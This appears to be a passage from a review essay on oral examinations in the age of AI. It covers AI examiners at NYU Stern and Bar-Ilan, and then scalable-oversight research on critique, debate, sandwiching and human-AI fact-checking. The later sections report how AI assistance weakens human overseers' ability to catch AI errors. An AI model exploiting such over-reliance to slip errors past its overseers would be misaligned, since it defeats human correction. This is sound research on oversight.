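Five or six students sit around a table with their laptops and share their screens. Each student in turn draws a question from a paper bag, reads it aloud, and explains their code as they write it. Students get two minutes for a basic question in the first round and three minutes for a harder one in the second. The lead teacher asks the questions, a second teacher marks the answers and watches for misuse of AI, and an assistant keeps time. Students may look things up and ask an AI to explain an error message, but they may not have it write code.

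The teachers prepare a sheet for each question with a hint, a harder follow-up and a simpler version. In one question, students have to find a matrix (a grid of numbers) that multiplies a point's horizontal coordinate by 4 and halves its vertical one. A student who succeeds quickly then has to find the matrix that reverses the change, and a student who is still stuck after the hint gets an easier task. The sheets mean that examiners don't have to improvise and that students who draw the same question get similar follow-ups. Technical skill and conceptual understanding each count for 40% of the mark, and problem-solving and communication together make up the other 20%.

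Students write code in this exam as well as explain it, so it tests some of the independent ability that a viva about finished work can miss. However, each student answers for only about five minutes, and some who did badly complained that the random questions were unfair. Barba and Stegner argue that nobody can fake such a live performance, and a class average of around 80% reassured them. They do not compare the marks with another measure of ability or report how closely different examiners would agree, so the exam's accuracy is uncertain.

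The group format reduces the number of days needed for exams more than it reduces staff time. Three staff working for five hours comes to about 16 minutes of staff time per student, compared with about 9 for each of Ellis's five-minute exams. Writing 60 questions and their follow-ups also took considerable work, although the teachers can reuse at least some of them.

### Examining only a sample of students

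*Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating* (Brumby, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes marking everyone's written work as usual, then orally examining perhaps 10% of students, who would learn shortly beforehand that they had been chosen. At 17 minutes per student, the vivas for a class of 628 would take about 18 hours, compared with 180 if everyone were examined. Universities already re-mark a sample of work to check that markers are consistent, so the vivas could become part of that process.

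But a university would then have direct evidence of understanding for only one student in ten. A sample can give a fair picture of the class, but it misses most individual students who do not understand their work. The main reason to trust the other students' marks would be that the prospect of a viva had made them study what they submitted. This is plausible, but Brumby and colleagues describe no trial that measured this effect. They also leave open what a university should do when a student's viva is much worse than their written work.

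Even on short notice, students have some time to rehearse, so the examiner still needs to change conditions and ask for modifications. One teacher at Akbar's workshop calls a different subset of students each week rather than selecting students only once. Students don't know when their turn will come, so they all have a reason to keep up.

### Fairness and fluency

A viva can give students too little credit when they understand the material but struggle to express it, or too much when they sound confident. Universities have plenty of advice on reducing both errors, but much less evidence about which adjustments work. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report satisfaction rates of 72–96% after various improvements to oral exams, but students can be satisfied with an exam that still misjudges some of them.

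#### Stammering

About 1% of adults stammer. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, points out that marking schemes often reward "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response", and that examiners may mistake a stammerer's silent block for ignorance. The usual 25% extra time neither resolves the block nor eases the pressure of speaking live. Hurst recommends removing references to delivery from rubrics unless the exam is testing speaking itself. This is easy to do and clearly sensible. The Conversational Exam, for example, could score explanations only for their content.

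Hurst also suggests recorded presentations followed by written questions and answers. To keep this secure, students could type their answers in a supervised room, where an examiner could still ask follow-up questions.

Even a simple adjustment, such as extra time, can go wrong. Barba and Stegner at first gave students entitled to extra time an additional minute or two without telling the group, to protect their privacy. One student complained because they preferred to see the extra time. In the second round of exams, the teachers used visibly different timers, but only after getting each student's agreement. This is only one case, but it suggests that examiners should discuss adjustments with students beforehand.

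#### Anxiety and lack of practice

Anxiety was a concern in 41% of the studies that Torab-Miandoab and colleagues reviewed. The University of Sydney's *A guide to Honours oral exams* warns that a traditional viva may test how well students cope with pressure instead of what they have learned. The University of Waterloo's *Implementing Oral Assessments* recommends offering an optional practice attempt. Challen and Zilles cite research that gives this some support, in which students in large programming courses were less stressed after their first oral exam. This is a good reason not to let a student's first oral exam decide their degree, although it does not show that later marks were more accurate.

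Wright and Ji argue that students who have spent years debating in class keep their advantage even when polish is removed from the rubric, since everyone still has to speak to show what they know. They want universities to teach academic conversation before using it to assess students. That would help students with more than exams, but it needs teaching time that a university may not have planned for.

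#### Speaking in a second language

Teachers disagree about how vivas affect students working in a second language. Benini and colleagues warn that many students write better than they speak. The University of Sydney business teachers think conversation can help, because grammar matters less than in an essay and an examiner can ask what an unclear sentence meant. Both could be true of different students, but neither source compares results by language background. Teachers at Akbar's workshop discussed letting students choose the language if they ask, which would be fairer where an examiner speaks both languages well enough.

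#### Fluent bluffing

A confident student can fill several minutes with true but general statements, and a good first impression may raise the marks for everything that follows. Questions with definite answers are a useful defence. In the invented viva, for example, a student who talks smoothly about robustness can still be wrong about whether the median moves. The University of Waterloo also suggests recording vivas so that another examiner can check the marks. That examiner may be just as impressed by a confident voice, so marking a written transcript instead could help.

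## Oral examination by AI systems

An AI examiner can question students at any hour without taking up a human examiner's time, for a few dollars or less per student. Two universities have already used one for exams that counted toward students' grades. New York University's Stern School of Business ran a spoken exam, and Bar-Ilan University in Israel ran a typed one.

### The NYU Stern voice examination

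Ipeirotis and Rizakos built their system for the product management course whose students could not explain their own projects. It conducted the final exam for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Students could take the exam at any time within a nine-day window, and they praised this more than anything else. The exam lasted 22 minutes on average in the autumn and 30 in the spring.

Three AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions, ran the exam in turn over a commercial voice service. The first checked the student's identity. The second asked about the student's project, including its goals, its data and how it might fail. This agent had a summary of the project but not the slides or code, so it could not ask about particular claims in them. The third discussed one of eight business cases from the course, such as the home-buying programme of the property company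 Zillow.

A panel of three models from different companies then marked the transcript: Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and GPT-5 from OpenAI.

1. Each model worked alone and gave 0 to 4 points on each of five criteria: framing the problem, metrics and economics, risk and ethics, experimentation, and communication. It had to quote the transcript in support of each score.
2. Each model then read the other two models' scores and reasons, without knowing which models had written them, and revised or defended its own.
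3. Claude, acting as chair, read everything from both rounds, set a final mark out of 20 and wrote feedback for the student.

A $99 monthly subscription covered all the speaking time. Marking cost about $0.29 per exam in the autumn and an estimated $0.96 in the spring, when the chair was a more expensive version of Claude. A university that used up the subscription's allowance would pay roughly $3.40 for a 30-minute exam. These figures leave out staff time, including the four to eight hours it took to write a new exam and its rubric.

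The autumn exam had faults that most human examiners would have avoided. In 31% of its questioning turns, the agent asked several questions at once, against its instructions. Ipeirotis and Rizakos then added a program that caught such turns and made the agent ask again, which cut the rate to 11%. When students asked the agent to repeat a question, it tended to reword the question in a way that changed its meaning. It also mistook a few seconds' silence for a dropped call and interrupted students who were thinking. Raising the silence limit from 5 to 15 seconds did not solve this.

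The agent was also bad at choosing cases at random. In the first six days it picked the Zillow case in 6 of 7 exams, so early students could have told later ones what to prepare. In the spring, ordinary code picked the case instead, and no case came up in more than 22% of exams.

In surveys after the exam, 70% of autumn respondents and 66% of spring respondents agreed that it had tested their actual understanding. Most also found it more stressful than a written exam, though the share fell from 83% to 63% after the repairs.

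### Agreement within the grading panel

The three models agreed much more often after reading each other's assessments. The table counts each of the five criteria separately for every student.

| | Autumn, before | Autumn, after | Spring, before | Spring, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three gave the same score | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Scores differed by 2 points or more | 11% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
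| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after allowing for chance, and researchers conventionally treat 0.80 as good. (Sarne and colleagues give 29% as the NYU figure after discussion, but in the published paper it is the figure before.)

Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models reasoned with each other rather than just drifting towards each other's numbers, because Gemini, the most lenient model, moved furthest. But Gemini also started furthest from the overall average, so it would have moved furthest if all three had simply compromised. In the autumn, the models' first-round averages were 16.3 for Gemini, 13.7 for GPT-5 and 13.0 for Claude, for an overall average of 14.3. Gemini then came down by 1.3 points, while Claude went up by 0.9 and GPT-5 by 0.3. Gemini and Claude each covered about two-thirds of the distance to the overall average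 and GPT-5 about half, which is much the same pattern that simple compromise would produce.

The written justifications are better evidence of reasoning. In one published example, a model lowered two scores after reading its peers' objections but defended two others with passages from the transcript. It lowered the communication score because of the student's "severe disfluency", which is a worrying reason if the student stammers or is speaking a second language.

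Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies choose the better of two answers in 400 test pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the panel contains about as much independent information as

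$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger panel. Its nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. Neither study used exam transcripts, so the figure for the NYU panel could be higher or lower.

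Whether discussion makes AI judges more accurate seems to depend on how much the judges differ from one another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a scientific topic, showed them a debate, and then let them discuss it with each other. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of seven that mixed models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Panels of three showed the same tendency, but too weakly to rule out chance.

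*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) also provides direct evidence in favour of discussion. Small models from the same three companies as the NYU panel rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The ratings they agreed on after discussion were closer to the human reviewers' verdicts than the average of their first ratings was. Groups of copies of one model did not benefit from discussion.

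This is a good reason to think discussion may have improved the NYU marks. But Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues could measure an improvement only because they had the human verdicts to compare with. At NYU, agreement between the models rose from 29% to 74%, which could have happened whether they converged on the right marks or the wrong ones.

NYU's rule for sending exams to a person has the same weakness, because it cannot pick out an exam that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini have all marked wrongly in the same way. A person checks an exam if the final marks from Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point, or if Gemini's mark is more than two points from their midpoint. In the spring, the rule picked out one exam in 37.

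The instructor and a teaching assistant marked all 36 autumn exams themselves. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's, but after reading the other models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their stricter scores. Those scores may well have been right, since the instructor had been lenient partly because the course had taught some topics poorly. However, a marker who has been persuaded by the AI's evidence is no longer an independent check on it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call the comparison informal and say that proper validation would need experts to mark exams without seeing the AI's scores.

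One result does suggest that the marks reflected what students knew. Experimentation had the lowest average in the autumn, 1.94 out of 4, and the instructors realised that they had spent too little class time on it. After they gave it more time, the average rose to 2.70 in the spring. The students, the exam software and one of the grading models had also changed by then, so the extra class time may explain only part of the rise.

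### The Bar-Ilan typed examination

At Bar-Ilan, Sarne and colleagues examined all 247 students in an operating systems course in spring 2026. Students could use AI to write the code for the course's three programming exercises. In each exam, they had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about their code, in Hebrew or English, with the code on the same screen. They sat 546 exams in total.

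1. Before each exercise, an AI drew up a list of possible topics, such as whether the program checks that a new process has started properly. Staff removed about 15% of these, for example because students could answer from the assignment instructions alone.
2. During the exam, ordinary code offered the AI examiner a few topics. The examiner, which had the student's program, chose one and wrote a question about particular lines, which the screen highlighted.
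3. The examiner scored each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more normally led to a harder question, and 2.5 or less to an easier one.
4. Afterwards, a second agent, the code reviewer, scored the program without seeing the exam. A third, the grader, scored the exam transcript without direct access to the program.
5. A fixed formula gave 75% of the final grade to the exam and 25% to the code.

In one exam, the examiner pointed to an empty function that was supposed to respond to signals (messages from the operating system) and asked why the student had not printed the result there. The student gave a practical reason, to keep count of the signals, but missed the technical one, that printing at that moment is unsafe. The examiner gave this answer 3 out of 5. The student's next two answers scored 4 and 5, and the whole exam scored 91 out of 100.

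Separating the two graders should stop tidy code from raising the mark for a poor explanation. The separation is incomplete, because the grader marking the explanation still receives any code the examiner quoted, the examiner's scores, and the code reviewer's opinion of how machine-generated the program looks.

The system also records whether the student appears to have written the code, based mainly on whether they mention details that only someone who had worked on the program would know. Staff see this record, but it does not affect the grade. One student's code showed strong signs of being machine-generated, but the student explained it well and scored 92. Another could not explain a command in their own script, said they had not written that line, and scored 69. The system recorded authorship as "not established" in 19 of the 461 exams the researchers analysed. Nobody has tested how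 often the system is right about authorship, so it was sensible to keep this out of the grade.

The AI models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average, and cloud computing added about $200 for the whole term. Staff spent about 80 hours building the system and 40 running it, plus some time reviewing topics and recordings. A human examiner would have needed about 146 hours just to ask the questions. Most of the saving in staff time would therefore come in later terms, although the examiner would also have had to read the code and mark the answers.

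### What the Bar-Ilan scores measure

Sarne and colleagues had no human marks to compare the exam scores with, so they tested whether the scores related to other measures as scores for understanding should. They set numerical criteria before extracting any exam data for analysis. The main criteria applied to the third exercise, for which every student expected the AI exam.

| Criterion | Result (95% confidence interval) |
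|---|---|
| Correlation with code quality is clearly below 0.30 | −0.07 (−0.21 to 0.06) |
| Correlation with overall grade average is clearly above 0.10 | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.52) |
| The correlation with grade average is clearly the higher of the two | Difference of 0.49 (0.31 to 0.66) |

All three criteria were met. The researchers also made two predictions about the course's automatic tests of the code. They correctly predicted that the tests would barely separate students, and the median score was 100 on both exercises that used them. They also predicted that students who expected the automatic tests to decide their grade would do better on them than students who expected the AI exam. Those students did no better, but with so many perfect scores a difference would have been hard to see.

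The argument for validity is that a score for understanding should not simply repeat the score for code that an AI may have written. It should also rise with grade average, because students who understand this course will usually understand others. Random marks would not repeat the code score either, but they would not rise with grade average.

Many other exams would also pass both tests. Marks in a history exam, for example, would probably correlate weakly with the quality of a student's AI-assisted code and more strongly with their grade average, but they would not show whether the student understood the program. The correlation of 0.42 is good evidence that the Bar-Ilan exam measures something academic, but much weaker evidence that it measures understanding of the submitted code.

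Writing skill is one alternative explanation. Students who typed more got higher exam scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.44 on the three exercises. Adjusting for length reduced the correlation between exam score and grade average on the third exercise only from 0.42 to 0.35, so answer length does not explain most of it. But a student can write clearly and confidently without writing much, and the researchers did not measure clarity or confidence.

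The near-zero correlation with code quality is also hard to interpret. If all students wrote their own programs, those who understood more should have written better ones, so a near-zero correlation would count against the exam. It counts in the exam's favour only if AI did much of the coding. That is plausible in a course that allowed AI use, but Sarne and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not test this.

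A more direct test would be to question students both on their own program and on a similar one they had never seen, much as Oertel's experiment compared familiar and unfamiliar code. If the exam measures understanding of the submission, students should do clearly better on their own program. Researchers could also check whether exam scores predict how well students can modify their programs under supervision.

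### How much one exam can show

Sarne and colleagues tested the grader's consistency by running it five more times on 50 of the transcripts. The scores for a given transcript typically varied by less than two points out of 100, and the intraclass correlation was 0.98. The grader was much more consistent than most pairs of human examiners, but each rerun scored the same questions and answers.

When the same student sat two exams on different exercises, the scores correlated at only 0.31, close to the 0.34 between the two human-run exams in Ellis's course. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two such exams has a reliability of about 0.48. Reaching 0.80 takes nine exams, which would cost about $12 per student in model fees and last nearly two and a half hours. Like Ellis's figure, 0.31 may underestimate the reliability of a single exam. Sarne and colleagues suggest measuring that reliability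 by examining students twice on the same program, and they recommend basing a grade on more than one exam.

### A wrong deduction, appeals and retakes

For the third exercise, the course staff gave students a faulty file. The AI code reviewer deducted points for the fault in 148 of 216 reviews. The course later added 7 points to the code score of every affected student, which raises a final grade by a little under 2 points. Some human markers might have made the same mistake, but someone on a team of markers would probably have recognised the file as the staff's own. Running the AI reviewer again would probably not have helped, because its scores for the same program were almost identical each time.

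Students filed 23 appeals, and the teaching assistants upheld 16, two of them only in part. Thirteen of the 23 arose from the faulty file. Only five appeals challenged the exam score, and all five succeeded. At NYU, two students asked for a new mark and neither got one. Few students appealed at either university, so these outcomes are weak evidence of which system was more accurate. Students also rarely complain about marks that are too high, so appeals almost never reveal those errors.

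Bar-Ilan students who were unhappy with a grade could ask to retake the exam, and the last attempt counted. The 54 students who did so scored a median of 11 points higher on their last attempt than on their first. Some may have studied their code between attempts. But regression to the mean would raise scores even if nobody had learned anything, because students ask for a retake after an unusually bad result, which is partly due to bad luck that probably won't recur.

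A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a student scores 15 points below average, and that first and second attempts correlate at 0.31. The best prediction for the second attempt is 0.31 × 15, or about 5 points below average, a gain of 10 points without any learning. Two attempts at the same exercise probably correlate more strongly than that, so the real effect is likely smaller. Even so, a policy that allows retakes on request and counts the last attempt will tend to favour students who ask.

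### Checking AI examiners against people

Nobody has yet validated either system against human examiners. At Bar-Ilan, teaching assistants read samples of the questions, answers and scores and thought them sound, but they had no marking scheme and did not measure how closely they agreed with each other. Sarne and colleagues plan a study in which people mark a sample of exams without seeing the AI's scores. It will also measure agreement among the human markers, which matters because the AI cannot be expected to match their scores if they disagree among themselves.

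Other projects have also compared AI markers with human ones. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) tested conflict resolution and project management through conversations. Human experts agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.45 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the AI marker agreed with them about as well. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), the AI's scores for how clinicians talk to patients were about as close to the consensus as those of the better human raters.

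These results make it plausible that AI can mark a transcript about as well as a person, at least with a good rubric. But *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when people disagree, comparing an AI with their pooled verdict can make the AI appear to equal or beat them. A study of transcripts also tests only the marking. If an AI examiner asks poor questions, human and AI markers may agree perfectly about the answers and still learn little about the student. To test the questioning as well, some students would have to be examined by both a human and an AI.

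Challen and Zilles show that a system can pass careful tests and still mark real students too generously. Their typed exam at the University of Illinois also uses two agents. One talks to the student but can't see the answers, while the other holds the rubric and advises the first on what to ask next. Before using the system, they tested it on 11 simulated students, including one that tried to extract the answers and one that confidently made things up. The topic was an invented scientific procedure, because a model playing an ignorant student might otherwise reveal real knowledge from its training. All 11 got the grades they should have, and the system passed all 619 automatic checks.

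Challen and Zilles then tried the system in a small course, where it gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. After the term, a different model re-marked the complete transcripts and gave the top grade to only 2. When the original model re-marked them, it changed about two-thirds of its grades. During the live exams, it had apparently given full credit for points that students made only after very specific questions. Challen and Zilles also marked ten transcripts themselves but gave the same grade on only six, so their marks could not settle which set of AI grades was right.

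They now plan to base the official grade on a fresh reading of the whole conversation. Bar-Ilan's grader already works from the complete transcript, but it can see the scores the examiner gave during the exam, so its grade is not fully independent of them.

### Hidden help during the exam

An accurate mark is of little use if someone else supplied the answers. The two universities controlled this very differently.

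| | NYU Stern | Bar-Ilan |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Wherever the student chose | A dedicated room, with no invigilator and the door unlocked |
| Computer | The student's own | A workstation locked to the exam |
| Recording | By the student, with webcam and microphone | By two cameras in the room |
| Checks on recordings | Instructors could review them | The instructor watched about five minutes of every hour, at double speed |

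At NYU, a student could have had a second AI listen to the questions and supply answers through an earpiece or on another screen. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that if the student repeated the answers naturally, neither the transcript nor the video would reveal the cheating. Follow-up questions don't help, because the second AI hears them too. A friend could also have helped from outside the camera's view. The exam was harder to cheat on than an unsupervised essay, but it was not secure.

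Bar-Ilan's locked workstation prevented students from opening an AI in another window, the easiest way to get AI help. Students left their belongings in a corner of the room. The instructor found no violations but checked only about a twelfth of the recordings, so a student who glanced at a phone once would probably have escaped notice. A camera may also miss smart glasses or a small earpiece. Sarne and colleagues list no check of whether the right student was at the workstation.

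They argue that hidden help would mostly have raised weaker students' scores and so reduced the correlation between scores and grade average. This is a fair reason to doubt that cheating produced the overall result, but it doesn't rule out that any one student cheated.

Both universities could have had someone supervise their exams in person. Challen and Zilles did this in a pilot, running their exam on locked-down university computers. An invigilator can watch many students at once, whereas a human examiner usually questions one at a time. With 30 workstations, all 546 Bar-Ilan exams would fit into 19 sessions, or between five and six hours of supervision.

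## What scalable oversight requires of the human judge

Universities can examine students because they have decided what the students should know. It is less clear what an overseer should know. Scalable oversight gives people AI help with work they cannot reliably judge alone, so it cannot require them to understand all of that work. How much they need to understand depends on the method and on what happens when the AI help is wrong.

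### The human's part in each method

Suppose an AI has written a program that deletes the accounts of customers who have not logged in for two years. The program wrongly counts customers who have never logged in as inactive, so it also deletes the account of someone who signed up yesterday and has not logged in yet. An overseer who knows a little programming has to decide whether the company can run the program.

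With AI critique, another AI lists possible faults, and the overseer decides which are real and serious. Once the critic points to the right line, the overseer only has to confirm the fault with new accounts, not find it, but also has to reject false complaints. This works only if checking a fault is easier than finding one. The overseer also depends on the critic to mention the faults that matter, because a list of five trivial ones can look just as thorough. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for faults in code, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

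In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the overseer picks the winner. One might argue that the program is safe, and the other that it mishandles accounts with no login date. The dispute about the whole program then narrows to a question about one line, which the overseer must be able to settle. Debate also assumes true arguments are generally more persuasive than false ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, add that the ideal judge starts out neutral and does not know which answer the AI favours. Someone who has used the AI for months and found it usually right will struggle to be that judge. According to Jain and colleagues, experiments have found that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge does not, but does little otherwise.

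In assisted rating, the AI does part of the overseer's work, such as running the program on some test accounts, collecting the relevant lines, or recommending a verdict. The overseer gives the final rating and has to know when to rely on this help. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind says that people who trust the AI too much do worse when it is wrong than they would have done alone, and that people who trust it too little still make mistakes when it is right.

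### Sandwiching experiments

Nobody can yet test how people will supervise an AI that outperforms every expert, because nobody could grade the results. Researchers instead use "sandwiching", in which the AI is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts.

1. The researchers choose questions that experts can answer reliably, but on which the AI makes some mistakes and non-experts make more.
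2. Non-experts answer the questions with the AI's help and without any help from the experts.
3. The researchers score their answers against the experts', and compare the result with the scores of the non-experts alone and the AI alone.

If a method brings non-experts close to the experts' level, it might also help experts supervise an AI that is better than they are. Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2022, and people with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone.

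Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its conversations and suggest a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. On questions of factual knowledge, many people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the AI's. People sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages on these questions when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they did not, and they did best when they sent none. This evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the experiment's other task, which asked about long stories that people had no time to read.

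An invented example shows why this strategy matters. Someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, so they score 70% alone. The AI is right on 75% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person accepts the AI's answer whenever they don't know, they score

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.85.$$

The person and the AI together beat either one alone, but the person has corrected the AI only where they already knew the answer. On questions beyond the person's knowledge, the pair scores 75%, the same as the AI alone. A good sandwiching result therefore has to beat the strategy of correcting the AI only where the person already knows the answer, as well as beating the person and the AI separately.

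Recchia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with questions too hard for most people to answer unaided. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, while people who chatted with it before answering were right 69% of the time (p = 0.003). Another group, who also read AI-written arguments for both answers, scored 73%, not significantly different from the AI alone.

### Combining human and AI fact-checking

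Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a way for people to improve on an AI that was better at fact-checking than they were. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. Trained fact-checkers had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

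The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Paid raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = 0.012). The gain is small because the raters decided only 15% of the sentences.

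The raters had not seen the AI's work at this stage. Jain and colleagues then compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
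| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is calculated from the rest of its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy, and is not a published figure.) Search results with quotations were the only kind of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped raters when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but made raters significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its overall verdict and its confidence in that verdict.

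Raters who saw arguments for both verdicts did not over-rely on the AI, but they scored only 64.9%. This was not a strong test of debate, because nobody had trained the AI to argue and these raters were shown about twice as much text as any other group.

Finally, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations. Using these raters' majority votes on the 280 sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the raters had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the gain. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so accuracy would probably be slightly lower on new sentences.

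In a later round, raters from the same pool averaged 82.7% without assistance, up from 75.1%. Search results and quotations no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the AI's full output and confidence lowered their scores (p = 0.004).

Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but this did not significantly improve their results. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) similarly found that performance pay made no meaningful difference when people checked labels suggested by an AI. People who viewed AI more favourably corrected fewer of its wrong labels.

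### Fewer corrections with AI help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up also led by Jain, found more cause for concern. It draws on 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, covering 3,957 questions on matters such as deception, bias and unsafe actions by AI agents. The most common answer among three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The raters and the model often erred on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

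The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Change in raters' accuracy | Overall | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
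| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors with either kind of help. Their accuracy on detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. They also did not test the search results and quotations that had worked best in the earlier study. Still, the drop is large and appeared with both AIs. The researchers could not recover the lost accuracy by choosing between human and AI answers afterwards. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings, even the best rule for each did slightly worse on average than relying on either the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

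### Confirmation bias after twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when they have more time to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

For each question, participants first gave the probability that each possible answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, knowing that the model was usually but not always correct, and gave new probabilities. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help check that answer. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI, and gave their final probabilities.

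Participants with the research list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers, without the roughly 16 hours of research each of them did.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the suggestions in its research lists were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

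Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. This is plausible, but all the participants saw GPT-4's answer before researching the questions. A group that did the research without seeing the answer would have shown how much of the error came from the AI's influence and how much from the difficulty of the law or surgery. The participants were also not experts, and experts might have known where to look for a contradiction.

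### Accuracy of the pair or understanding by the person

These experiments bear on a dispute about how much the human judge must understand. One view is that only the combined accuracy of the human and the AI matters. A doctor can use a blood test without being able to explain its chemistry, and Jain's raters improved the AI's results without anyone testing their understanding. The other view is that the human must understand enough without the assistant's help to notice when it is wrong, because otherwise the human does not serve as a check on it.

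An average can hide the difference. If the AI is right on a share $p$ of questions, and assistance changes raters' accuracy by $d_R$ when the AI is right and by $d_W$ when it is wrong, the overall change is

$$p\,d_R + (1-p)\,d_W.$$

In Shi's study, Gemini's assistance raised raters' accuracy by 11.5 points when Gemini was right and lowered it by 14.4 points when it was wrong. Gemini was right about 63% of the time, so the overall gain was about 2 points (0.63 × 11.5 − 0.37 × 14.4). If a better AI were right 95% of the time and had the same two effects, the overall gain would be about 10 points, even though raters would still be much worse at catching its errors than they were without assistance. As an AI becomes more reliable, average accuracy depends less on whether people can correct it. Studies should therefore report accuracy separately for the cases where the AI was wrong, even if accuracy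 is their only concern.

Combined accuracy is the right standard when a developer can keep measuring it on cases like those that matter and can tolerate the remaining errors. In fact-checking, for example, trusted experts can check a random sample of sentences every month. If accuracy stays at 91%, it hardly matters whether each rater could explain each verdict.

The overseer's own understanding matters more when nobody has the right answers to check against, when a single error could do great harm, or when the AI may behave differently from before. Someone deciding whether an AI agent should control a company's servers may face all three. If this person's good record comes from cases where the AI was nearly always right, it shows little about whether they would notice when the AI was wrong. The AI helping them may also share the faults of the system under review, or be that system.

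Measuring combined accuracy also depends on human understanding, because an expert must first produce the correct answers. Jain and colleagues expect this to become harder as AI improves. In an online discussion with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, one reader argued that a capable enough AI could predict what a human committee would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate, and argued that checking them would take some human input.

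Noticing an error requires less understanding than doing the work. The overseer of the account-deletion program needs to realise that a missing login date is a special case and find out what happens to it, but does not need to be able to write the program. Alakmeh's students who understood an application but could not finish the code might make good overseers. The understanding required will vary by task, and the Cognitive Integrity Threshold is one attempt to define a minimum.

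### Why the human's judgement has to be independent

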